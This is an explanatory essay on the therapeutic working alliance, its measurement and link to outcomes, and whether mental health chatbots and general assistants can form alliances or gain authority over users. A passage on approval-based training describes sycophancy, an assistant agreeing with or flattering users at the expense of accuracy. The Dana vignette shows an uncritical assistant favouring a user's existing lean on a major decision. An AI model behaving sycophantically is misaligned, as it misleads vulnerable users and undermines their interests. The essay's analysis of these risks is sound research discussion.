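# Therapeutic Alliance and the Authority of Conversational AI

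## What the working alliance is and how well it predicts outcomes

The working alliance is the collaboration between a client and a therapist. It has an emotional side, the bond between them, and a practical side, their agreement on the goals of treatment and the tasks meant to achieve them. Clients who report a stronger alliance tend to do better, and this holds across schools of therapy with very different methods.

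People now ask chatbots questions they might once have kept for a therapist or a close friend, such as whether to leave a partner or whether a fear is reasonable. Some use a therapy chatbot, such as Woebot or Wysa, which is built and offered for mental health support. Others use a general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Therapy research is also a sensible place to look for why people would take a program's word on such matters, because therapists cannot compel clients to do anything and can influence them only if they are willing to listen.

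Authority is standing that leads a person to accept another's word on what is true or what to do without checking it. Deference is following advice because of who or what gave it, and researchers can use it to measure authority. A woman defers to a chatbot if she follows its advice on sleep because the chatbot gave it, rather than because its reasons convinced her. An alliance is different from both, since a client can like and trust a therapist and still argue with every suggestion.

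### Bond, goals and tasks

The idea of a working alliance began in psychoanalysis, where Freud and his successors noticed that treatment depended on the patient's conscious, cooperative relationship with the analyst. The American psychologist Edward Bordin gave the idea its modern form. Therapies had multiplied so fast by the 1970s that he feared each therapist would end up with a separate method. In *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (1979), he proposed that every therapy contains an alliance made of agreed goals, assigned tasks and a bond between patient and therapist, and that the strength of this alliance accounts for much of how well the therapy works.

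*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) includes a conversation that illustrates each part of the alliance. The client is in the fifth session of cognitive behavioural therapy for generalised anxiety disorder, and the homework is to keep a diary of situations and thoughts.

The client's stated goal is to get over some recent worries. The therapist answers that they first need a common understanding of the situation. The client soon turns out to miss a wilder self from before marriage and to be afraid of looking at it honestly. So the two have not yet agreed on what the therapy is for.

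The task is the diary, which the client calls "damned silly stuff" but offers to start anyway, because "you are the therapist". Horvath and Marx require more than this for agreement on tasks. Both people must see the tasks as relevant and effective, and each must accept responsibility for doing them. By that standard, the client is complying without agreeing. The bond is stronger, since the client trusts the therapist enough to make fun of the homework and then admit the fear.

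This client also explicitly offers the therapist authority, opening the session with "I think you are the expert" and soon asking, "aren't you going to tell me what I should do?" The therapist thanks the client for the trust, declines the role, and asks what exactly seems silly about the diary. In Bordin's account, this is how an alliance should go. The client might fill in the diary out of deference, but the therapist wants the client to see the point of it.

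The model fitted so many schools because Bordin did not specify which goals, tasks or bonds an alliance must have. A psychoanalyst and a patient agree to examine the patient's enduring ways of thinking and feeling, and the patient's task is to say whatever comes to mind. A behaviour therapist and a client may agree to change one specific habit, and the client's task might be to count assertive acts and note when they happen. Two people who plan to meet three times a week for years will care more about liking each other than two who expect to finish within three months, and discussing a person's most guarded experiences requires deeper trust than filling in a daily record form.

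Bordin also noticed that schools of therapy divide responsibility between therapist and client differently. Some therapists act more like caretakers and others more like consultants. Psychoanalysis and behaviour therapy, though otherwise very different, both have the therapist take charge to a large degree, while client-centred therapy emphasises the client's responsibility over the therapist's. A strong alliance is therefore compatible with a lot of direction from the therapist or very little.

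Earlier researchers had tried to influence clients more directly by raising their expectations, for instance by crediting the therapist with made-up status or expertise. Bordin distinguished his account from that work by focusing on how two people reach agreement, which he thought required them to state their hopes and expectations openly. The difference between agreeing to work together and seeming expert matters again with chatbots, which can seem expert in their first reply.

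Bordin thought the idea of a working alliance would also apply outside therapy, wherever one person seeks change and another offers to help bring it about. He gave the examples of teachers and students, community groups and their leaders, and parents and children. These examples involved only people, and it is disputed whether a program can take the helper's place in an alliance.

### How researchers measure it

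Bordin had little direct evidence in 1979. He cited a doctoral thesis and a review of forty-two patients at the Menninger Clinic, all of whom were in psychoanalysis or a therapy derived from it. Testing more widely required a measure that would work in any school of therapy. Adam Horvath and Leslie Greenberg published one, the Working Alliance Inventory, in 1989.

The inventory is a questionnaire built on Bordin's three parts. The original form has 36 statements, twelve for each part, which the respondent rates from 1 to 7. One bond statement is "My therapist and I respect each other", and one goal statement is "We agree on what is important for me to work on". Task statements cover, for example, whether the client thinks they and the therapist are working on the problem in the right way. Clients usually fill it in, but there are parallel versions for therapists and for observers who watch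 or listen to sessions.

Most chatbot studies use the short revised form, the WAI-SR. It has twelve statements, four each for bond, goals and tasks, rated from 1 (seldom) to 5 (always), and those studies report the mean. A client who answers 5 to every bond statement, 4 to every goal statement and 3 to every task statement scores 4.0, and so does one who answers 3 on bond, 4 on goals and 5 on tasks. The overall mean therefore can't show whether a client mainly likes the helper or mainly trusts the method, so finding out where a helper's influence comes from also requires the three subscores.

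Readers should also compare scores from different versions with care, because some versions use a seven-point scale and others a five-point one. In a trial of therapies for generalised anxiety disorder, *Comparative Efficacy of Brief Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy and Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, clients gave mean ratings of 5.92 for the psychoanalytic therapy and 5.87 for the cognitive behavioural one on the seven-point scale. Both ratings are high, and they are almost the same even though the therapies come from rival schools. They are equivalent to about 4.3 on the five-point scale.

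Therapists and clients rate their alliance differently. *Accuracy of therapist perceptions of patients' alliance* cites Georgiana Tryon and colleagues' 2007 meta-analysis of 53 studies. In it, therapists' and clients' ratings correlated at only 0.36, and therapists clearly underestimated how highly their clients rated the relationship.

In *Therapeutic alliance in individual adult psychotherapy*, Saxler, Schindler and colleagues (2024) counted 48 instruments for measuring the alliance, with more based on Bordin's model than on any other. But according to Flückiger and colleagues, the best-known instruments share less than half their variance, so two studies of "the alliance" may be measuring rather different things.

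### How well it predicts outcomes

Meta-analysts have pooled the studies several times. Horvath and Dianne Symonds made the first attempt in 1991. Martin, Garske and Davis followed in 2000, Horvath and Bedi in 2002, and Horvath with three colleagues in 2011. The 2018 synthesis by Flückiger and colleagues is the largest of the series, with 295 independent samples and about 30,000 clients. It lists the earlier results alongside its own:

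| Meta-analysis | Samples or studies | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Horvath and Symonds (1991) | 26 | 0.26 |
| Martin, Garske and Davis (2000) | 79 | 0.22 |
| Horvath and Bedi (2002) | 100 | 0.21 |
| Horvath and colleagues (2011) | 190 | 0.28 |
| Flückiger and colleagues (2018) | 295 | 0.278 |

A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other. Squaring 0.278 gives 0.077, so differences in alliance are associated with about 8% of the variation in client outcomes. The other 92% reflects everything else, including the severity of the problem, luck and measurement error.

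If 200 clients are split evenly between stronger and weaker alliances, and half of the 200 improve, a correlation of 0.28 corresponds to 64 improved clients in the stronger group and 36 in the weaker. (The improvement rates are 50% plus or minus half the correlation.) The groups are hypothetical, and the even splits keep the arithmetic simple. The example shows why therapists take a correlation of this size seriously, even though eight per cent of the variance in outcomes sounds like very little.

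The correlation is similar across many conditions. After adjustment for overlap among results from the same study, it ranged from 0.20 in cognitive behavioural therapy to 0.28 in interpersonal therapy, and the differences between types of therapy were no larger than expected by chance. Clients', therapists' and observers' ratings all predicted outcome about equally well. The correlation was weaker in treatment for substance use (0.14) and eating disorders (0.15). Results also varied widely between studies, and Flückiger and colleagues attribute about 70% of that variability to real differences between the studies. Although the average is well supported, this variability makes it a poor guide to any particular clinic.

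The closest human evidence for chatbots comes from treatment delivered over the internet. The 2018 synthesis included 23 samples of therapy by internet, email, video or phone, with 1,178 clients, and found a correlation of 0.275 between alliance and outcome, almost the same as in person. *Alliance in internet-based interventions* (2026), a meta-analysis of 40 samples and 2,864 participants, found a lower correlation of 0.21. Of the three parts of the alliance, agreement on tasks correlated with outcome at 0.25, agreement on goals at 0.19, and the bond at 0.12. Agreement on tasks therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in outcomes, and the bond for under 1.5%. In online treatment, a client's confidence in the work seems to be a better sign of progress than warmth towards the helper.

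That counts against the assumption that feeling understood explains most of therapy's benefit, but it doesn't show who or what people obey. These studies mostly measure symptoms, general functioning and dropout, and a client can improve on all three while still checking everything the therapist says. Clients who defer completely may also fail to get better.

### Whether the alliance causes the improvement

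Alliance and outcome could be correlated even if the alliance has no effect on outcome. Clients who improve early may credit their therapist, and some people may be easier both to get on with and to treat. The timing of the ratings gives some support to the first explanation. In the 2018 synthesis, the correlation was 0.22 when clients rated the alliance in the first five sessions and 0.30 when they rated it near the end, when they had a fair idea whether the therapy had worked. The early correlation corresponds to about 5% of the variation in outcome.

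No ethics committee would let researchers deliberately assign clients to a bad therapeutic relationship, so researchers have had to use indirect methods to study whether the alliance affects outcomes.

One method is to adjust for possible confounders, such as severity at intake. In 66 studies that reported the correlation between alliance and outcome both with and without such adjustment, it fell only from 0.25 to 0.22. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 60 samples with 6,061 participants and also found that the association remained after adjustment. However, adjustment cannot account for confounders that the studies did not measure.

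A stronger method compares each client with himself or herself. Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues (2020), in *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms*, gathered 17 datasets covering 5,350 patients and ran the same analysis on each, over the first seven sessions. In simplified form the model was:

next session's symptoms = β₀ + β₁ × this session's alliance + β₂ × this session's symptoms + error

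Alliance and symptoms are measured here as departures from the client's own average. The comparison is between each client's better and worse sessions, so a client who rates everything highly cannot produce an effect just by doing so. The coefficient β₁ was −0.065, which means that when clients rated the alliance one standard deviation above their own average, their symptoms at the next session were about a fifteenth of a standard deviation below their average. The effect is small, but it is in the direction we would expect if the alliance helps.

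The relationship also runs the other way. Clients who arrived with worse symptoms than usual rated the alliance lower at the end of that session (coefficient −0.148). This coefficient is about twice the size of the one for the alliance's effect on symptoms, but the two aren't directly comparable, because symptoms had about 50 minutes to affect the alliance rating, while the alliance had about a week to affect symptoms. Flückiger and colleagues describe the pattern as an upward spiral, in which relief and collaboration reinforce each other.

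Some doubts remain because the same client filled in both questionnaires, so a good week at work could raise both scores. Clients who are anxious to please may also overrate the relationship and keep quiet about ruptures, the strains and breakdowns that occur in most long treatments.

Researchers have also tried to separate the therapist's contribution to the alliance from the client's. Some therapists form better alliances than others across their whole caseload, and some clients form better alliances than others with the same therapist. In 2007 Baldwin, Wampold and Imel separated these two effects in *Untangling the Alliance–Outcome Correlation*. Therapists with stronger alliances on average had clients who did better, while differences among one therapist's clients did not predict outcome. This suggests that something the therapist does matters. Coyne, in a later doctoral dissertation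 at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describes the results of the few studies that made this separation as mixed. If the helper does account for much of the effect, this matters for chatbots because a company that changes its assistant changes the helper for every user at once.

Recent work suggests that both client and therapist contribute to the alliance, and that part of the process starts before they meet. *A multilevel meta-analysis of client and therapist predictors for alliance quality* (2025) pooled 130 studies with 12,449 clients and 2,840 therapists. Later alliance correlated at 0.39 with rapport building and at 0.34 with the client's readiness for treatment. *Therapeutic Change May Begin before the Therapist and Patient Ever Meet* (2025) reports that changes in the alliance before the first meeting predict later improvement. Since there is nothing to rate yet, these must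 be changes in what the client expects of the relationship. Alliance questionnaires may therefore partly measure hope that the client had before therapy.

The alliance probably makes a modest contribution of its own to outcomes, but researchers cannot confidently attribute the full 8% to it.

### Training on approval

Developers train general-purpose assistants partly on approval, which has no close parallel in a therapist's education. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the answer they prefer from each of many pairs. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well with the second model. Some developers also use ratings from ordinary users. The method makes assistants more helpful and more pleasant, but people often prefer an answer that agrees with them, so training can also reward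 agreement for its own sake. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

This complicates the use of alliance scores with chatbots, since two of the inventory's three parts measure agreement. Flückiger and colleagues advise therapists that agreeing on goals and tasks does not mean accepting whatever the client proposes, and that a strong alliance often comes out of negotiation. The therapist with the thought diary negotiated, but a sycophantic assistant could have told the same client that the diary was silly and dropped it, and the client might have rated their agreement highly.

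## The view that the bond gives a chatbot influence

One explanation for why people take a chatbot's word is that they have grown attached to it. They confide in the program, feel understood, and come to give its suggestions the weight they would give a trusted person's. On this view, when an assistant readily agrees with its users, the warmth they feel toward it both raises its alliance score and makes them more receptive to its advice. Psychotherapy theorists have described a similar mechanism since the 1960s, and the argument about chatbots relies heavily on their work.

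### How therapists gain influence

*Social Influence Research in Counseling* (Heppner and Claiborn, 1989) traces the formal study of therapy as influence to *Persuasion and Healing*, a 1961 book by the American psychiatrist Jerome Frank. Frank compared psychotherapy with religious healing and other practices in which a demoralised person confides in a recognised helper, who offers hope and an explanation of what is wrong. The helper tries to change what Frank called the assumptive world, the deep beliefs about oneself and others through which a person interprets events. A man who assumes that his colleagues despise him will find contempt in a neutral email. He is unlikely to drop the assumption because a stranger tells him it is false, but he might if he hears it from someone he trusts.

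The counselling psychologist Stanley Strong made the idea testable in 1968 with a two-stage model. First the counsellor establishes themselves as expert, trustworthy and attractive, which here means likeable and similar to the client. Then the counsellor uses that standing to change what the client thinks or does. Strong based the model on laboratory research on persuasion. If a counsellor tells a client that her perfectionism is exhausting her, but she blames her workload, the disagreement makes her uncomfortable. She can resolve it by changing her mind or by deciding that the counsellor has poor judgement. The more highly she thinks of the counsellor, the harder it is to dismiss the counsellor's judgement.

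Strong and Ronald Matross revised the model in 1973 to give the client a larger part. A counsellor's power now depended on how much the client needed what the counsellor had to offer, and two forces could work against it: opposition, which is disagreement with the advice itself, and resistance, which is reluctance to be influenced by that particular counsellor at all. A bond should mostly reduce resistance, since liking an adviser makes the advice more welcome but not more convincing.

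A later theory, which Peter Fonagy and Elizabeth Allison helped to develop, centres on feeling understood. Its main concept is epistemic trust, which Fonagy, Luyten and colleagues (2014), in *Epistemic Trust, Psychopathology and the Great Psychotherapy Debate*, define as "trust in the authenticity and personal relevance of interpersonally transmitted knowledge". According to the theory, nobody can work out the purpose of many tools and customs just by looking at them, so children have to rely on what others tell them. Believing everyone would be dangerous, so people are wary by default, but they become less wary of someone who seems to grasp what is going on in their mind. A 2019 interview with Fonagy is titled *Trust comes from a sense of feeling one's self understood by another mind*, and it is disputed whether a program counts as another mind.

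Fonagy and colleagues use the theory to explain why rival therapies work about equally well. Each school gives patients a model of their own minds, and any of these models can make patients less guarded if they recognise themselves in it. Patients then become curious about how the therapist thinks, and eventually start learning from people outside therapy. The step from recognition to openness is worrying for chatbots because, if feeling recognised makes people receptive to advice, it may do so whether the advice is good or bad.

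There is little direct evidence for the theory. In February 2020, Fonagy told a reader that his team was still trying to validate a questionnaire for epistemic trust. Yirmiya and Fonagy have since applied the theory to generative AI in *Mentalizing Without a Mind* (2025). They doubt that a program without consciousness or moral feeling can gain lasting epistemic trust.

### What survived of Strong's model

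Strong's model set off two decades of research, but little of it was about influence. Of the 56 studies in Heppner and Claiborn's review, most of them published between 1981 and 1988, 45 looked at what makes a counsellor seem expert, attractive or trustworthy. Only 31 measured any change in attitudes, intentions or symptoms, and about half of those asked volunteers how they thought they would respond as clients. In 37 of the studies, volunteers read, heard or watched material that lasted about 12 minutes on average, instead of talking to a counsellor.

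The most consistent finding about first impressions supports the bond view. Counsellors who smiled, nodded and leaned forward seemed more likeable, more trustworthy and more expert. Clients can rarely judge a counsellor's skill directly, so they may treat attentiveness as a sign of it.

Strong's three qualities also proved hard to tell apart. In *Multidimensional perception of counselor behavior*, 202 people watched filmed interviews by Carl Rogers, Albert Ellis and Fritz Perls and rated each therapist on 36 scales. The ratings formed the three expected groups for Rogers and Perls but only two for Ellis. Researchers who later analysed real clients' ratings found something close to a single impression of a good counsellor.

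This overlap makes the evidence on outcomes hard to interpret. In a 1980 study of real counselling, LaCrosse found that clients' ratings of expertness after the intake session accounted for 31% of the variation in how far they later reached their goals. Attractiveness added 2.8% and trustworthiness 1.3%. Prince-Mador, Perron and Charbonneau, in *L'influence interpersonnelle et les gains thérapeutiques escomptés en counselling*, likewise found among 126 people that only perceived expertness was associated with what they themselves expected to gain from therapy. These results favour competence over the bond. However, clients' ratings of attractiveness and trustworthiness in LaCrosse's study also correlated strongly with outcome when taken alone. When ratings are correlated with each other, a regression can attribute most of the variation they jointly explain to just one of them.

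In 1983, Kerr and colleagues had counsellors in a high school take on either a friendly or an expert role. The friendly role worked better against resistance and the expert role against opposition, as Strong and Matross's distinction would suggest. The same team's laboratory study also found that the friendly role worked better against resistance, but it found no difference between the roles against opposition. If the pattern holds for chatbots, warmth would make users more willing to consider a suggestion, but they would still have to find it convincing.

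Research supports the general idea that clients do better with a helper they believe in. *Therapist and treatment credibility in treatment outcomes* (2024) pooled nine studies with 1,161 clients and found a correlation of 0.35 between a therapist's perceived credibility and the client's outcome, or about 12% of the variation. The correlation for the treatment's credibility was only 0.15, across 27 studies. Better outcomes were therefore more closely associated with belief in the therapist than with belief in the method. However, nine studies are few, and the plausible range for the higher correlation is 0.18 to 0.51. Credibility also covers both competence and honesty, so the result can't show how much of a therapist's influence comes from the bond.

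### From venting to asking for advice

With a chatbot, the process would run as a loop. A user confides something small, and the chatbot acknowledges the details and the feeling without criticism. The user feels understood and confides something larger, which gives the chatbot more to respond to. After enough of these exchanges, the user asks the chatbot what to do.

Müller and Eckhardt (2026), in *When Users Turn to AI for Mental Health Support*, found parts of this loop in Reddit comments by people who use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Users who felt safe and felt that the chatbot responded with empathy found it easier to confide in it. They also controlled the conversation in a way clients in therapy do not, and they idealised the chatbot, seeing it as better than they would expect a person to be. People who post about their chatbot are probably more attached to it than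 most users, so the comments are weak evidence of how common this is.

Constant availability speeds up the loop. A weekly therapy client has five sessions in five weeks, while someone who opens an assistant most evenings may have thirty conversations in that time. The chatbot user can also write while still upset, when comfort is most welcome, whereas the client has several days between sessions to calm down and decide what to raise.

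Memory of earlier conversations makes each reply seem to come from someone who knows the user. Getting advice from anyone else would also take more effort, because the user would have to explain the whole story again.

Suppose Dana coordinates deliveries for a furniture company. One night she tells an assistant that her manager blamed her for a late lorry in front of the whole team. It replies that public blame for something outside her control would upset anyone. She writes on three evenings the following week, and the assistant mentions the lorry once without being reminded. In the third week she admits that she now sits in the car park for ten minutes before she can go in, which she hasn't told her husband. In the fourth she asks for help with an email to the manager, who responds well to it. In the fifth the manager refuses her leave, and she types, "You know what it's been like. Should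 I just resign?"

Dana puts the question to the assistant because it seems to have the whole story. In Strong's terms, the first stage is complete, though nobody intended it. In Fonagy's terms, Dana is no longer wary, and an answer will feel meant for her in particular.

Yet the assistant has only what Dana chose to type, mostly on her worst evenings. It has no record of the ordinary days when work was fine, or of her savings unless she mentioned them. A therapist also hears only one side, but is trained to notice that and ask about the rest. Dana may feel thoroughly understood even though the assistant has a badly skewed sample of her life.

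The purpose of the conversations has also changed, without the open agreement on goals that Bordin had in mind. Dana first wanted comfort, and an uncritical listener is often good enough for that. By the fifth week she wants a judgement on a serious decision, and an uncritical reply would probably favour whatever she already leans towards.

If the assistant recommends resigning and Dana resigns, that alone would not show deference. The bond played a part only if the same words would have influenced her less coming from a source she had never confided in, such as a careers website.

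### Experiments on responsiveness

Psychologists have tested the early steps of this loop directly. Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026), in *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, ran two experiments on what makes people feel close to a chatbot. In the first, 163 people in Italy chatted with one about whatever they liked. The conversations lasted eight minutes, according to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI*. Background instructions gave the chatbot one of three styles: warm and empathetic, factual without emotional language, or the model's default.

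People found the warm version more empathetic and human-like than the other two, felt closer to it, and reported a greater sense of belonging after the chat. The default version scored much like the factual one, so in this experiment the closeness came from a few lines of instruction that any developer could write. Telari told Dolan that many public chatbots have since become warmer.

The second experiment, with 158 people, kept the warm and factual styles and also varied the topic. The chatbot asked either small-talk questions or personal ones, adapted from Fast Friends, an exercise that psychologists use to create closeness between strangers. The analysis supported this sequence:

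deeper questions → more self-disclosure → greater perceived responsiveness → more closeness

This is most of the loop in Dana's story. The style of the replies mattered more than the depth of the questions. Deeper questions raised closeness only indirectly, by getting people to say more about themselves. The researchers controlled the questions and the style but only measured disclosure and perceived responsiveness, so the order of the middle steps is less certain. People who had already warmed to the chatbot might both tell it more and judge it more responsive.

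In another set of experiments, reported in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found that AI created more closeness than human partners did in emotional conversations, but only when participants believed the AI was a person. *Study finds emotional bonds with AI can rival human conversation* reports that 492 people took part, each in one 15-minute text chat. Dana knows she is writing to a program, so she would probably feel less close to it than if the same replies seemed to come from a person. Telari and colleagues' results suggest that she could still feel closer to a warm program than to a cold one.

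### Four weeks with Woebot and Wysa

A conversation of eight or fifteen minutes can't show whether closeness lasts. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, Xu (2025) followed 26 university students in New Zealand for four weeks. Each used Woebot for two weeks and Wysa for two, in random order, and was encouraged to spend five to ten minutes a day with the chatbot. The students saved screenshots of moments that felt emotionally important and discussed them in weekly interviews.

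Eighteen of the 26 students described a bond with at least one of the chatbots. For seven of the 18, it was only a "light bond", which participants compared to a friend who is not too close or a long-distance coach. Bonds formed among students with low well-being scores (7 of 12) and among those with higher scores (11 of 14). The study used chatbot versions from September 2022 to May 2023, which were fairly primitive by current standards and ran mainly on prewritten conversation paths, so some attachment was possible without a fluent language model.

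The interviews support the theory's claims about availability and memory. Students said that daily check-ins helped the relationship develop. One described Woebot bringing up something from an earlier chat: "It made me feel like he remembered and cared about what I'd shared." More students bonded with Woebot, which chose the topics and gave advice, than with Wysa, which mostly listened and let the user lead. This suggests that being directed did not put most of these students off. However, the two apps differed in many other ways, and some students found Woebot's control of the conversation frustrating.

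The bonds with Wysa broke easily. One student told it about a bad mood, hoping for comfort, and got a list of hotlines. Another stopped feeling the bond when reminded that Wysa was "just an app" whose developer needed good ratings. That student was now thinking about the developer's motives, the kind of wariness that epistemic trust is supposed to reduce.

The students had volunteered to try a mental health chatbot, and most of them studied computer science. They also knew that an interviewer would ask about the relationship every week, so the rate of 18 in 26 can't be taken as an estimate for users in general. The interviews also raise a problem for the theory. Useful advice was one of the things that made students feel attached, so good advice may create the bond as well as being valued because of it. Dana's assistant had already helped with a successful email before she asked about resigning,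 so she may trust it for its record as much as for its warmth.

### Closeness without compliance

The experiments and the diary study support the first half of the view, that responsive replies make people feel close to a chatbot. But they measured feelings and perceptions, not whether anyone followed the chatbot's advice.

Research on counsellors gives a reason to distinguish between saying one will follow advice and following it. Ruppel and Kaul, in a 1982 study that Heppner and Claiborn describe, showed volunteers a videotaped counsellor who made suggestions about career planning. Volunteers were more inclined to say they would follow the suggestions when the counsellor seemed trustworthy, but this made no difference to whether they followed them.

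The elaboration likelihood model, a later theory of persuasion by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, offers an explanation. According to the model, people rely on cues such as a speaker's likeability when they lack the motivation or ability to think an argument through. When a question matters to them and they can think about it, the quality of the argument counts for more. Opinions that people adopt without much thought are also less likely to affect what they later do. A bond might therefore sway Dana on how to word an email but have much less influence when her salary is at stake. The model also allows for a bond to sway people on questions that matter to them, since someone exhausted and upset late at night may be unable to weigh an argument.

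People can also be very close to someone whose judgement they don't trust. Many people have a friend they would ring first in a crisis but would never ask about money. Dana could tell the assistant everything, miss it when it is offline, and still follow her sister's advice about the job.

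## The view that a chatbot cannot be party to an alliance

Some philosophers and clinicians could accept every detail of Dana's story and still deny that she has an alliance with her assistant. Their objection, which is almost as old as chatbots, is that two parties must enter into an alliance, and here only Dana has done so.

### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the first well-known chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966. Its most famous script imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who often reflected a client's words back. The program searched each sentence for keywords and rearranged the user's words by fixed rules. It could turn "I am unhappy about my job" into "How long have you been unhappy about your job?" When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

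Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without looking ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the request. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes entirely from the patient. ELIZA's users likewise assumed it had a purpose that it did not have.

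Users' reactions to ELIZA alarmed Weizenbaum, who built it. Grodniewicz and Hohol note in *Waiting for a digital therapist* (2023) that the program was supposedly good enough to convince some users that they were talking to a human therapist. But Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build it and knew what it was, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. She may simply have wanted privacy, as she would when writing a diary. Weizenbaum took her request as a sign of how readily people become emotionally involved with a program.

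The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues suggested that hospitals short of therapists could use such programs to treat several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum had assumed that helping someone with emotional troubles means sharing in their experience and recognising it from one's own. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that nobody should give certain jobs to a computer, however well it might come to perform them.

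### Goals, commitments and care

Later critics give more specific reasons, several of which correspond to parts of Bordin's model. One reason concerns goals. The therapist with the thought diary disagreed with the client about what the therapy should be for, but an assistant asked for help with "some worries" will often just adopt that as the goal. Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, call this "goal mirroring". They also rename the bond "perceived alignment" and describe the tasks as a matter of compliance, because the two sides have not jointly endorsed them.

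Cadena and colleagues would replace the word "alliance" with "nexus", meaning a connection between things of different kinds. The three clinicians sort conversations with AI into three levels. At the informational level, a system lists the steps of a breathing exercise or the early signs of a breakdown. At the supportive level, a user who has slept badly since a divorce gets sympathy and general advice but no disagreement. At the third level, the system would explore the divorce, the user's earlier relationships and who can help, then work out a plan with the user and challenge them where necessary. The clinicians would measure an alliance only at this third level, which they think no current system has reached.

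This objection concerns how chatbots behave, so better behaviour could answer it. Part of the evidence is a 2024 comparison in which chatbots' written replies seemed more empathetic than psychotherapists' but contained fewer clarifying questions. Models have changed a great deal since then. Cadena and colleagues also set an oddly strict standard when they say that genuine agreement requires earlier challenge. A client and a therapist can agree within ten minutes that the client's panic attacks should stop. This counts as an agreement because the therapist was free to object and would have objected to a bad goal, which a sycophantic assistant might accept.

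Some users of fully automated apps report a "lack of agreement upon goals". This was one of five themes that Tong and colleagues (2023) found in what users told them, according to the summary of their qualitative study in CORC's *Is it possible to form a digital therapeutic alliance*.

Other critics object to what a chatbot is, so changing its behavior would not resolve their objection. In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy*, Sedlakova and Trachsel (2022) consider whether conversational AI is a tool or an agent. They conclude that it cannot be an equal partner in conversation, as a human therapist can, and that its role should be limited to specific functions.

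One argument for this view draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom's account of language, in which anyone who asserts something commits to giving reasons for it, and others may hold them to that commitment. A therapist who tells a client "You handled that well" can expect the client to ask why, and will look careless without an answer. A chatbot can produce the same sentence, and current assistants readily give reasons too, so the objection must be that the chatbot doesn't owe anyone those reasons and loses nothing if they are bad.

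Grodniewicz and Hohol doubted in 2023 that mental health chatbots were even agents, because the chatbots could do so little. That doubt has less force now that assistants can work through long tasks on their own, but a program can pursue a task without any stake in whether the user recovers.

The simplest objection is that the bond is one-sided, because nobody returns the user's warmth. Woebot told users that "we can get through this together", and Grodniewicz and Hohol answer that it is no more "together" with them than an umbrella is with its owner in the rain. A human therapist may also be bored by a client, or dislike one, and hide it well. But even a bored therapist has accepted responsibility for the treatment and knows that the client exists. Critics can argue that clients rely on this responsibility more than on the therapist's private feelings.

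### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers who want to measure an alliance with a chatbot usually start with a questionnaire from human therapy and replace "therapist" with "app" or the product's name. Lederman and D'Alfonso (2021), in *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance*, call this unsatisfactory. Some parts of a human alliance may have no counterpart in an app, and an app may matter to its users in ways that a questionnaire about therapists doesn't cover. Akbarzadeh and Akbarzadeh's scoping review *Beyond Alliance Scores* (2026) calls this problem "construct transport" in its subtitle. A construct is what a questionnaire is meant to measure, and a questionnaire written about a person may not measure the same thing when it is applied to a program.

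The questionnaire item "My therapist and I respect each other" is true only if the therapist respects the client. Someone rating the same statement about a chatbot might rate only their own respect for the chatbot, or how polite its replies were.

The Digital Working Alliance Inventory, a six-item questionnaire for apps, mostly avoids this difficulty by leaving out the mutual part. One of its bond items, "The app supports me to overcome challenges", could be true of a simple device such as an alarm clock. The change to the goals part matters more here, because "We agree on what is important for me to work on" in the human version becomes "I trust the app to guide me towards my personal goals" in the app version. This replaces agreement with willingness to be led, which is close to granting the app authority. If people with high scores followed an app's advice more often, that would be partly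 because the score already measures their willingness to be led.

Satisfaction can also enter the score directly. *Large Language Model-Powered Conversational Agent Delivering Problem-Solving Therapy (PST) for Family Caregivers* (2025) measured alliance as the sum of four ratings from 0 to 10, covering feeling heard, working on the right topics, the fit of the approach and overall satisfaction. A caregiver who gives 5 to each of the first three and 9 to satisfaction scores 24, the same as one who gives 6 to everything. The scale comes from human therapy, so the overlap is not unique to chatbots, but it makes an alliance harder to distinguish from a pleasant experience.

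Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?*, reviewed 28 studies, 12 of them about AI chatbots. Despite the title, they aimed to define a digital alliance and did not test whether one exists. Their definition adds two elements to Bordin's three: user engagement, and the "facilitators and barriers" that influence outcomes. Neither seems to belong in a definition of alliance. Several of the studies measured engagement by counting messages, so a user who writes compulsively would score highly. Technical errors, one of the barriers, may damage a relationship without being part of it.

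The reviewers' evidence on goals is also weaker than it first appears. Sixteen studies reported some form of goal alignment, but in two of them the chatbot set the goals at the start, and in a few others a human set them before users began the program. Most of the research relied on users' own reports, and the reviewers found no long-term studies. The review does establish that many users describe something resembling the parts of an alliance, but the critics can accept this without giving up their view.

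Xu, who ran the diary study of students, later worked with four colleagues on a larger one, in which 56 people used two chatbots, Wysa and Youper, over four weeks. According to CHI 2026 map's review of *Affective and Goal-Oriented Factors of Relationship Formation in the Digital Therapeutic Alliance* (2026), the team found two groups of questions that users answered in similar ways, which they called affective support and goal-oriented assistance. Users' control over the conversation also contributed to the relationship. Trust and satisfaction accompanied good support and assistance but did not separately explain the relationship.

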